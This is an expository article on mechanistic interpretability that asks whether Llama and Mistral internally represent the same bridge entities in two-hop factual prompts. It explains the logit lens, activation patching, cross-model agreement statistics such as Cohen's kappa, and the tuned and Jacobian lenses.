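# Do Llama and Mistral Represent the Same Entities Internally? Evidence from the Logit Lens

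## What would it mean for Llama and Mistral to represent the same entity?

Meta's Llama and Mistral AI's Mistral are families of large language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next. Both companies have published the trained weights of the models discussed here, so outside researchers can record the intermediate numbers a model computes to predict each word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would reach that answer by way of Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Similarly, "The founder of the company that makes the Kindle is" leads to Jeff Bezos by way of Amazon. In some models, researchers can read such a missing word from the internal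 vectors. The question is whether separately trained models, particularly Llama and Mistral, form the same unstated entities when they complete facts like these. No large study appears to have given both families identical prompts of this kind and compared the unstated entities one by one, so the answer has to come from narrower studies, some of them on other models.

### From prompt to answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

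h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is a token's hidden state, the vector for that token after layer ℓ. Attention adds a(ℓ) at that layer, and the MLP adds m(ℓ). The sequence of a token's hidden states across layers is its residual stream.

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the hidden state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row, u(w), for every token w in the vocabulary, and the score of w is the dot product

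score(w) = u(w) · norm(h(L)).

A final step turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same normalisation and matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer.

The two most important positions in the prompt are the last token of the named entity, here "Dallas", and the last token of the prompt, here "is", where the model predicts the next word. We call these the entity position and the answer position. Attention has to carry information from the entity position to the answer position, but we can't tell from the output alone whether that information represents Dallas, the state of Texas or Austin.

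*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows every hidden state for the Dallas prompt in a grid, with tokens across and layers upwards. It applies the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that also accounts for the average effect of the layers above, to Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. At the entity position, "Texas" ranked high from layer 6, while the top word was still "Dallas", and became the top word at layer 28. At the answer position, the top word was "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" after that.

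The Dallas prompt is a two-hop prompt, meaning that its answer requires two linked facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave the definition that later work follows in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, a study of Llama 2. They write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. A two-hop prompt chains two triplets that share a member, called the bridge entity. Here the triplets are (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin), and the bridge entity is Texas. The matching one-hop prompt, "The capital of Texas is", has the same answer but requires only one fact. Yang and colleagues use only relations with a single object or one best-known object. This restriction matters for companies because they can have several founders. The Kindle prompt has one natural answer, but a prompt about the iPhone would require choosing which of Apple's founders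 counts.

A correct answer does not prove that a model passed through the bridge entity. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model could have learned to go directly from one to the other. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a two-step path through Texas and a direct path in parallel.

### The models

Most of the evidence on the two families comes from the models below, which date from 2023 and 2024. Both companies have released newer models since.

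| Model | Developer | Date | Layers | Vector width | Vocabulary | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | July 2023 | 32 | 4,096 | 32,000 | standard |
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | July 2023 | 40 | 5,120 | 32,000 | standard |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 80 | 8,192 | 32,000 | grouped-query |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 32 | 4,096 | 32,000 | grouped-query, sliding window |
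| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | Meta | April and July 2024 | 32 | 4,096 | 128,000 | grouped-query |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 70B | Meta | April and July 2024 | 80 | 8,192 | 128,000 | grouped-query |

The Mistral figures come from *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), and the Llama 3 figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024). The layer counts and widths for Llama 2 are inferred from those in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), because *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the newer models kept most of the first LLaMA's architecture. The numbers for the 70B model are those of a 65B predecessor. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026), which applied the logit lens to both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, lists the same layers, widths and attention types for that pair.

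Because the models have different numbers of layers, researchers often give a layer's position as a relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

The attention column probably matters less for short factual prompts than it appears to. In standard attention, each of the parallel units, called heads, has its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to find and copy information from other tokens. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share them, which saves memory and time. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 heads and 8 sets of keys and values. Sliding-window attention limits how far back a token can attend within one layer, to 4,096 tokens in Mistral 7B. A prompt of a dozen tokens fits well inside that window, so the limit has no effect when the model processes it, though it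 may have shaped the weights during training. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) describes Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a common variant trained further to follow instructions, as working without this limit.

Vocabulary matters more because the logit lens outputs tokens. On a sample of English text, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. A company name that Llama 2 splits into pieces may be a single token in Llama 3, so the lens would show a fragment in one model and the whole name in the other. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 have vocabularies of the same size, but not necessarily with the same tokens.

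These models were trained separately, but they are also not fully independent. Jiang and colleagues present Mistral 7B as a transformer with a few changes compared to Llama, and it matches Llama 3 8B in number of layers, vector width, number of heads and inner width of the MLP (14,336). The first LLaMA was trained on web crawls, Wikipedia, books and code, and Llama 2 on a new mix of publicly available text. Jiang and colleagues do not describe Mistral's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much text the two families share. If both models form a representation of Texas in the same way, similar design and overlapping training data are obvious possible explanations.

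### Three claims in one phrase

"Both models represent Texas" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a researcher can decode the same word from both models. But one word can refer to different entities. "Amazon" names a company and a river, and the decoded token alone does not show which one the hidden state concerns. Yang and colleagues use an even narrower measure, which tracks only the first token of a name, such as "Stevie" for the singer Stevie Wonder. Matching words in Llama and Mistral are therefore a reason to look further, but on their own they show little about what the models do with an entity such as Texas.

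A more demanding claim is that the entity plays the same part in both models' computations. Llama and Mistral would share Texas in this sense if each derived Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, so that replacing Texas with California inside either model changed the answer to Sacramento. They could also share it only to a degree. Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine several routes to an answer, from shallow matching of words that occur together to real two-step recall. Both models might contain the route through Texas, but one might rely on it while the other relies mostly on a shortcut.

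Another possible claim is that the two models arrange entities similarly. For example, both would place Texas near Oklahoma and far from Bavaria, and the same would hold for hundreds of other places. Measures of representational similarity test this claim. It applies only to a set of entities, because a single vector has no arrangement, and it does not establish whether either model uses these representations when it answers a given prompt.

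None of these guarantees the others. In their two-hop tests on Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues found that the state or country was readable at the answer position but that the model did not use it there. Llama and Mistral could both show "Texas" at that position, and a table of decoded words would record perfect agreement even if neither model used the state there. Two models could also agree on the whole map of American states and still differ in whether they use the state to find the capital.

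### Why the raw numbers do not line up

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both represent each token as 4,096 numbers after each of their 32 layers. Subtracting one model's numbers for "Dallas" from the other's would be almost meaningless, because a model's coordinates are largely arbitrary.

Two models can compute the same function with different hidden states. We can rotate every hidden state h of a model by the same rotation R, so that h becomes Rh, and adjust the weights to match. We replace every matrix W that takes its input from the residual stream with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, and apply R to the output of every matrix that adds to the stream. Since WRᵀRh = Wh, each part of the model receives the same input as before, and the output probabilities for every prompt stay the same. Llama's normalisation divides by the size of the vector, which a rotation doesn't change. It also multiplies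 each coordinate by a learned factor, but we can absorb these factors into the next matrix before rotating.

Suppose model A stores Texas as the two-dimensional vector (3, 1) and California as (1, 3). Model B is A rotated by 90 degrees, so it stores Texas as (−1, 3) and California as (−3, 1). The usual measure of how far two vectors point the same way is their cosine, which is 0.6 for Texas and California in both models. The cosine between A's Texas and B's Texas is 0, which would normally mean that the vectors have nothing in common, yet A and B give identical answers to everything. Llama and Mistral started from different random weights, and nothing in training pushes them towards the same rotation.

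Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in real models, individual coordinates do behave in special ways, contrary to the theory. They tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Coordinates still can't be compared directly between models, because one that is unusual within Mistral may not correspond to the coordinate of the same number in Llama.

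Properties that don't change when a model's hidden states are rotated can be compared across models. The word decoded through a model's own unembedding matrix stays the same because the matrix rotates with the hidden states. The distances and angles among entities within one model also stay the same, as does the effect of an edit on the answer. Each of the three claims is about one of these properties, so researchers can test the claims across models.

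### Reading a word and changing it

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from a run on another prompt, usually at the same layer and position. The later layers then recompute, and the researcher measures how much the output changes.

Zahedi and colleagues give a clear example from Gemma, using a one-hop prompt that asks for the capital of Russia. They replaced the hidden state with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Replacing it at layers up to 21 changed the answer to Tokyo, but from layer 22 on the answer stayed Moscow, because the later tokens had already received the information about the country. The Jacobian lens doesn't show this boundary. Across the country prompts, it ranks the country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 on, whether or not the hidden state still affects the answer.

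Decoding is also weaker evidence because the model predicts the next token at every position, and "Texas" is a reasonable prediction soon after "Dallas" whatever the prompt goes on to ask. If the lens decodes "Texas" there, it may be picking up a likely continuation or a general association rather than a step towards the answer, "Austin". Changing the state and checking how the answer changes can separate these possibilities.

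Patching also has a limitation. Copying the hidden state of "Oakland" over that of "Dallas" replaces the city along with the state, so the answer could become Sacramento even in a model that goes directly from city to capital. Testing for the bridge entity requires a narrower edit. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal features they had identified with Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Zahedi and colleagues replaced the part of Gemma's hidden state that pointed towards "Texas" with one that pointed towards "California". Making this edit at the Dallas token in layer 21 changed the model's answer from Austin, with 92% probability, to Sacramento, with 89%. Both results show a bridge entity affecting the answer, though in models from Anthropic and Google rather than in Llama or Mistral.

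A narrow edit may fail even when the model uses the entity being edited. On one-hop prompts that name a product and ask Gemma for the company behind it, swapping one product for another along Jacobian-lens directions produced the new company for 45% of pairs at the best layer. Copying the whole hidden state did so for 95%. The narrow edit missed many cases where the product affected the answer, so a failed swap in Llama or Mistral would be weak evidence that the model ignores the entity.

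## How does the logit lens read an entity, and how are two models' readings compared?

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses a calculation to turn its last hidden state into word scores. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied the same calculation to the hidden states of earlier layers. The model never does this itself, but the results were often readable. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, the middle layers usually gave a reasonable guess at the next token, and the later layers refined it. When the text had reached "an aut", for example, the top-scoring ending at some layers would have made "autoreceptor", but the model's final prediction made "autoregressive".

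Nostalgebraist tracked the word the model would eventually output. To look for an unstated entity, researchers use the same calculation but track a word that should not be the output, such as "Texas" as an intermediate step to "Austin". They have to decide beforehand which word to look for and what counts as finding it, and those decisions can favour one model when two are compared.

### From hidden states to a grid of words

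For the hidden state h(ℓ, t) of token t after layer ℓ, the logit lens computes

p(ℓ, t) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ, t))).

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. In Llama and Mistral, norm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of them all before applying the learned factors. Softmax turns the resulting scores s(w) into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v. Kongmanee (2025) gives the same formula for GPT-2 in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*.

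A researcher runs the prompt through the model once and saves every hidden state. A 12-token prompt gives 384 hidden states in a 32-layer model. The researcher then applies the formula to each one separately, which in Mistral 7B produces 32,000 probabilities per hidden state. These are too many to print, so researchers usually show a grid like the one Zahedi and colleagues made for the Dallas prompt. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), each cell normally shows the most probable token and one number: the token's probability, its rank, or the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary.

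Looking only at the top token misses a lot of information. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" has "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. A grid of top tokens would show only "France". A researcher searching for "Texas" therefore records its probability and rank in every cell, whether or not it comes first.

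Some words that the lens reads in the intermediate layers never become the output. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran with Llama-3.1-8B, a participant gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" highest, presumably as the start of "copilot". "Steward" looks like a rejected answer, whereas "Texas" in the Dallas prompt looks like a step towards the answer. Both appear in the lens as high-scoring words in the middle of the model, and we can tell them apart only because we understand the prompts.

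Intermediate layers are not guaranteed to be readable. Just as one model can be a rotated copy of another, a single model could rotate its hidden states differently at every layer and undo the rotations just before the output. The lens would then return nonsense everywhere except at the end. According to Nostalgebraist, GPT-2 does not work this way because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so a direction in the residual stream tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next.

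The logit lens works better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other open models. The paper proposes a variant with a learned correction for each layer. So if "Texas" appears in Llama's reading but not in Mistral's, the models may differ, or the lens may fit Llama better.

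### The same reading from different vectors

An invented example shows what the calculation does and why it makes two models comparable. Suppose models A and B have hidden states with three coordinates and a vocabulary of three words, and that the hidden states below have already gone through the normalisation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 2, −1) | (2, −1, 1) |
| Row for "Texas" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
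| Row for "Austin" | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Row for "Dallas" | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Scores (Texas, Austin, Dallas) | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

The score for "Texas" in model A is 1×1 + 2×1 + (−1)×0 = 3. The exponentials of the three scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probability of "Texas" is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67.

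Model B's hidden state has the same numbers as model A's in a different order, (2, −1, 1) instead of (1, 2, −1). B's unembedding matrix is reordered in the same way, so every score is the same in both models. The dot product of the two hidden states is 1×2 + 2×(−1) + (−1)×1 = −1, and each has a length of √6, so their cosine is −1/6, or about −0.17. As with the rotated models, the readings are identical even though the hidden states are not similar.

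We have to decode each hidden state with its own model's matrix. If we decode A's hidden state with B's matrix, the scores for Texas, Austin and Dallas become 0, 1 and −1, and the top word is "Austin" with a probability of 0.67. This result is a coincidence of how the coordinates line up, but it doesn't look suspicious because Austin is the right answer to the prompt.

Different hidden states can also produce identical readings. None of the rows in model A uses the third coordinate, so changing it from −1 to 1 would not change any of the three scores. Real vocabularies have many more words than a hidden state has coordinates, and the full list of scores constrains the vector much more than three scores do. But a researcher who records only the rank of "Texas" discards most of that list. Llama and Mistral could give "Texas" the same rank while their hidden states differed in almost everything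 else.

Probabilities are harder to compare than ranks because they depend on the scale of the scores. If we halve A's scores to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the order of the words stays the same, but the probability of "Texas" falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Separately trained models can easily differ in scale, so a probability of 0.3 in Llama and 0.2 in Mistral doesn't necessarily mean that Texas is more prominent in Llama.

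Both models need the same version of the formula because normalisation affects the scores. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which applies the lens to Llama 2 and Llama 3, writes the formula as W_U · h, with no normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, first passes each hidden state through the model's own normalisation. Leaving out the division by the root mean square multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which changes the probabilities but not the ranks. Leaving out the learned factors changes the relative weights of the coordinates, which can change the ranks as well.

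### Making the comparison fair

The two models should answer every prompt in the comparison correctly, because readings differ between right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on logit-lens measurements of the word each model output, such as its rank at every layer. Using only these measurements, the classifier was right 78% of the time about whether Llama 3 8B had answered a trivia question correctly, while always guessing "correct" would have been right 70% of the time. For Llama 2 7B the figures were 78% and 62%. If Llama knew a capital and Mistral did not, a difference in their readings could reflect only that gap in knowledge, not how either model reaches an answer it knows.

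Ni and Zou (2026) apply a strict version of this rule in *Silent Dissent*, which studies whether models that give in to a majority still represent the facts behind their original answer. They count a two-hop fact as known only if the model correctly completes the first hop, the second hop and the combined statement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met this standard for 9.2% of the 45,595 facts in Yang and colleagues' TwoHopFact dataset, and the other three models met it for between 3.2% and 8.7%.

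Comparing two models requires facts that both know, and there could be far fewer of these than facts that one model knows. If Mistral also knew 9.2% of the facts, the overlap would be about 390 facts for unrelated knowledge and about 4,200 for identical knowledge. The true number would probably be in between, since both models are likely to know the more famous facts.

The wording and format of the prompts should also match. Ni and Zou gave Llama its prompts in a chat format and the other models a plain transcript, because the chat format worked best for Llama on a separate set of development prompts. This was reasonable for testing each model individually, but a difference between their Llama and Gemma results could come from the format. Comparing a base Llama model with a Mistral model trained to follow instructions would raise the same problem.

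Names that split into several tokens also need care. Lincroft and colleagues note that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The cleanest solution is to keep only entities whose names are single tokens in both vocabularies. The form that follows a space should be used, since tokenizers usually give "Texas" a different token at the start of a line than in the middle of a sentence.

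Limiting the test to single-token names removes obscure towns and small companies and leaves mostly famous names, because tokenizers give single tokens to strings that are common in text. Ni and Zou keep longer names by looking up the first token of each important word and taking the best rank among them. They ignore words such as "University" and drop any token that two entities in the same item share. Without such precautions, a high rank for "New" could count as a reading of New York, New Mexico or New Jersey.

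Readings at the entity position and the answer position should be recorded separately. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the hidden states at "Dallas" can therefore reflect the request for a state, because "the state containing" comes first. If the prompt were "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", they could not. "Texas" might still be readable there, but only through its association with Dallas. Pooling the positions could also create false agreement. If Llama showed "Texas" only at "Dallas" and Mistral showed it only at the end of the prompt, a count of prompts where the state appears at any position would record a match.

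Choosing which layers to read is less straightforward. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), which compares models' written reasoning with their internal states, searches every layer for the first token of the bridge entity, because the layer where it is strongest varies between prompts and between models. This works for finding the entity anywhere in a model, but it gives deeper models more chances to succeed by accident. If a wrong word had a 1% chance of passing the test at each layer, and the layers were independent, it would pass at least once in 27% of prompts for a 32-layer model and 55% for an 80-layer model. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the real figures would be lower, but deeper models would still have an advantage.

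Reading both models at the same relative depths avoids this imbalance. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) applies the logit lens at the first and last layers and at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. These are layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 27 in the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, and layers 0, 20, 40, 60 and 79 in an 80-layer model based on Llama. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have equal layer counts, so this method compares same-numbered layers, provided both models are numbered from 0 or both from 1.

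Relative depth is only a convention, though, since nothing in training requires two models to do the same work halfway through. Plotting the rank of "Texas" at every layer avoids assuming that they do, and keeps information that a single number would lose. Kongmanee had GPT-2 find answers in several documents, and recorded both the first layer at which the correct token ranked first and the layer from which it stayed there. These layers were further apart when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. Gao's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B relies on a measure of first appearance, and two models could match on that even if the top word kept changing for several more layers in one of them.

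A one-hop prompt helps separate the lens's behaviour from the model's. For "The state containing Dallas is", both models should answer "Texas". If the lens first shows that answer at a relative depth of 0.6 in Llama and 0.9 in Mistral, a similar delay on the two-hop prompt is weak evidence that Mistral handles bridge entities differently. "Texas" may become readable later in Mistral whether it is the answer or the bridge entity.

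Rank and probability measure slightly different things, so it makes sense to report both. Liu and colleagues point out that a candidate with a probability of 0.01 could rank first after an open-ended beginning such as "The", but much lower after "Harriet Tub", where almost all the probability goes to one ending. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that probabilities from early layers can be poorly calibrated and uses only the last ten layers.

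Ranks depend on vocabulary size. The top 100 tokens make up 0.31% of Mistral 7B's vocabulary but 0.08% of Llama 3's, so the same cutoff is probably more lenient for Mistral. The choice of cutoff can also decide the result. Ni and Zou studied cases where a model had abandoned a correct answer after three scripted participants all asserted a wrong one. They measured how often the original bridge entity was still among the top-ranked tokens and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. They used the Jacobian lens, but choosing a cutoff poses the same difficulty for any lens.

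| Cutoff | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-4-E4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 100 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Top 500 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

With a cutoff of 10, Gemma and Llama look the same. With a cutoff of 100, the entity seems to persist in Gemma but not in Llama, and with a cutoff of 500 it appears to persist to some extent in both. Anyone comparing Llama and Mistral should therefore choose a cutoff before looking at the results, or report results for several cutoffs.

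Ni and Zou subtract the score of an unrelated entity, which serves as a wrong-entity control. They choose it from another fact in the same category that the model has learned, and make sure that it does not appear in the prompt. For the Dallas prompt, it could be Ohio. The word "state" may raise the scores of all American states, and some names may score highly whatever the prompt is about. A control from the same category shows how much of the score for "Texas" comes from such general effects.

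Subtracting a control rate can change which model appears to represent states more reliably. Suppose the correct state reaches the top 100 on 70% of prompts in one model and 55% in another, while a wrong state, used as the control, reaches it on 30% and 10%. The first model has the higher rate for the correct state, but the second has the larger difference, at 45 points compared with 40. Ni and Zou found a much lower control rate in their development data for Qwen3.5-4B, at 2% to 5% of readings.

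Several controls per prompt work better than one when the result must be yes or no. If the test is whether "Texas" ranks above a single wrong state, a lens that ordered the states at random would pass half the time. With nine wrong states, it would pass one time in ten. Even then, a pass shows only that the reading is specific to Texas, not that the model uses it.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

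Once each prompt has a yes or no for each model, we can check whether the lens reads the bridge entity on the same prompts in both models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it does so on 60 of 100 prompts in model A, on 50 in model B, and on 45 in both.

| | B reads it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads it | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A does not | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

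If the two models' successes were unrelated, we would expect both to succeed on 0.60 × 0.50 × 100 = 30 prompts. Both actually succeed on 45, which is 50% more. The models also agree on the 35 prompts where both fail, so they agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 prompts, a rate of 0.80. We would expect a rate of 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50 by chance.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for comparing two people's judgements, expresses the observed agreement as a share of what was possible beyond chance:

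κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used it in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) build on their method to compare language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and explain that raw agreement misleads because it depends on accuracy. Two unrelated models that each succeed 90% of the time will agree on 82% of prompts (81% from shared successes and 1% from shared failures), while two that each succeed half the time will agree on only 50%.

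Kappa cannot reach 1 when the models' success rates differ, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows. In the example, A succeeds on 60 prompts and B on 50, so they must disagree on at least 10. The highest possible agreement is 0.90, which gives a maximum kappa of 0.8, and the value of 0.6 should be judged against that maximum. If the lens works less well on Mistral than on Llama, Mistral's lower success rate will reduce the maximum kappa, even if the models treat every entity the same way.

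With only 100 prompts, the estimate is also rough. A common approximation puts the standard error of kappa at √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.08, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. This interval is too narrow if many prompts share a bridge entity, because prompts about Dallas, Houston and El Paso all test whether the model represents Texas. Ni and Zou had this problem with one of their measures for Qwen3.5-4B, where 54 readings involved only 18 bridge entities. Treating the readings as independent gave an interval from 0.78 to 0.92, while resampling whole entities gave a wider one, from 0.67 to 0.92.

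Yes-or-no counts also lose some detail. Goel and colleagues observe that two models that are both wrong count as agreeing even if they make different mistakes. Likewise, if the lens shows "Oklahoma" in Llama and "Houston" in Mistral when the target is "Texas", both readings count as failures and the table records agreement. With a cutoff of 100, ranks of 99 and 101 count as a disagreement, although they are almost the same. If we keep the ranks and the top few words for each prompt, we can check how often each of these cases occurs.

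The more serious problem is that some entities are easier for every model, but the calculation of chance agreement assumes that an unrelated model succeeds on a random subset of the prompts. Texas and Microsoft appear constantly in web text, so almost any large model will probably represent them in a way the lens can read. Small provinces and minor companies appear rarely, so the lens may miss them in every model. Kappa would then be high even for two models with nothing else in common, because both would succeed on the famous entities and fail on the obscure ones.

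Grouping the prompts by how often the entity appears in text can reveal this. The table below splits the same 100 prompts in two invented ways. Both splits keep the example's totals of 60 successes for A, 50 for B, and 45 shared by both, as well as its overall kappa of 0.6.

| Invented split | Entities | Prompts | A reads | B reads | Both | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency explains the agreement | Well known | 50 | 49 | 45 | 44 | 0 | −0.03 |
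| | Little known | 50 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 35 | −0.01 |
| Agreement remains within groups | Well known | 50 | 40 | 35 | 32 | 7 | 0.42 |
| | Little known | 50 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 28 | 0.61 |

A kappa of 0.6 can arise in two ways, and we cannot distinguish them from the overall kappa alone. Frequency may explain all of the agreement, which then comes entirely from the difference between famous and obscure entities. In that case, knowing that A succeeded on a little-known entity doesn't help predict whether B did. Alternatively, the models may tend to succeed on the same entities even among those of similar fame. That agreement needs a more specific explanation, which could be a similarity in how the models represent these entities or something about the prompts, such as an ambiguous city name.

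The uncorrected counts are the right evidence for whether Llama and Mistral both represent an entity such as Texas, even if they do so because both saw it thousands of times. Geirhos and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion when they read a kappa above zero as a sign of similar strategies. Frequency alone can produce such a value in models that work quite differently, so supporting that conclusion requires comparing the models within each frequency group.

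Goel and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of 130 language models and found that, among models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. However, they studied only answers, and the readability of an unstated entity could depend more strongly on frequency.

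Researchers don't have access to Mistral's training text, so they have to base the groups on estimates from public text. Rough estimates may be enough to separate Texas from a small province, but any group that still mixes famous and obscure names will keep some of the inflation. Restricting the comparison to single-token names makes the sample more uniform, but it also removes many of the obscure entities, on which the models could differ most.

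Kappa becomes unreliable in groups where nearly every reading succeeds. Among the well-known entities in the first split, the models agree on 88% of prompts, yet kappa is slightly negative because chance would produce about the same agreement. Real data show the same effect. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of court decisions, reports that ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11. For entities as famous as Texas, the raw counts are more informative than kappa. The most useful prompts for comparing Llama and Mistral involve entities that the lens reads some of the time in each model.

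## What does the logit lens miss, and do newer lenses see more?

A model can represent Texas in a hidden state without the logit lens showing "Texas". The lens finds an entity only if the model stores it in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode, and it reads one token at a time. Newer lenses relax one or both of these limits, usually by fitting an extra component to each model. They often find more, but the fitting can also make the two models' results differ.

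### Why early layers are hard to read

During training, the unembedding matrix multiplies only last-layer hidden states. If the next word is "Austin", training adjusts the row for "Austin" and the last hidden state so that their dot product rises. Training does not directly push a state at layer 8 toward a high dot product with that row. The logit lens therefore assumes that the model already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states.

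The residual stream makes this partly true, but the logit lens leaves out everything that the later layers add. In a 32-layer model, it skips two layers when applied at layer 30 and 24 when applied at layer 8. Some of what those layers add is similar for every prompt, which shifts the scores towards particular tokens. The rest depends on h(ℓ) and can move a concept from one direction to another. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* calls this movement representational drift.

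In an invented example, suppose a middle layer represents Texas as (2, 0), and the output matrix has the rows (0, 1) for "Texas" and (1, 0) for "Austin". The logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0 and "Austin" a score of 2, so its top score goes to "Austin" even though the layer represents Texas. If later layers move the value from the first coordinate to the second, the final vector is (0, 2) and the model outputs "Texas".

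### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for drift with a learned affine map at each layer, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A(ℓ) and adds a constant vector b(ℓ):

p(ℓ, t) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(ℓ)h(ℓ, t) + b(ℓ))).

Researchers leave the model unchanged and run ordinary text through it. They adjust A and b until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

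Σ p_final(w) log(p_final(w) / p_lens(w)).

For a model as wide as Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens has to learn about 16.8 million numbers per layer. Belrose and colleagues tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and less biased than the logit lens.

Matching the final output is a poor objective for finding bridge entities, though. At the answer position of the Dallas prompt, the final probabilities favour "Austin", so training pushes the map to use anything in the hidden state that predicts "Austin", including a representation of Texas. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unstated steps, and that it is less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting those steps.

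This could also produce false agreement between Llama and Mistral. If both answer "Austin", lenses trained to match each model's output may show "Austin" at similar depths even if only one model represents Texas as an intermediate step. The tuned-lens check in Gao's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B is therefore better evidence about answers than about bridge entities such as Texas.

### The Jacobian lens

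Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed a different correction in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens measures what the later layers do to a small change in a hidden state. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here the entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of a last-layer state for each small unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier state. The lens averages these tables:

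J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

taken over many prompts, over every token position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The reading is then

softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)h(ℓ, t))).

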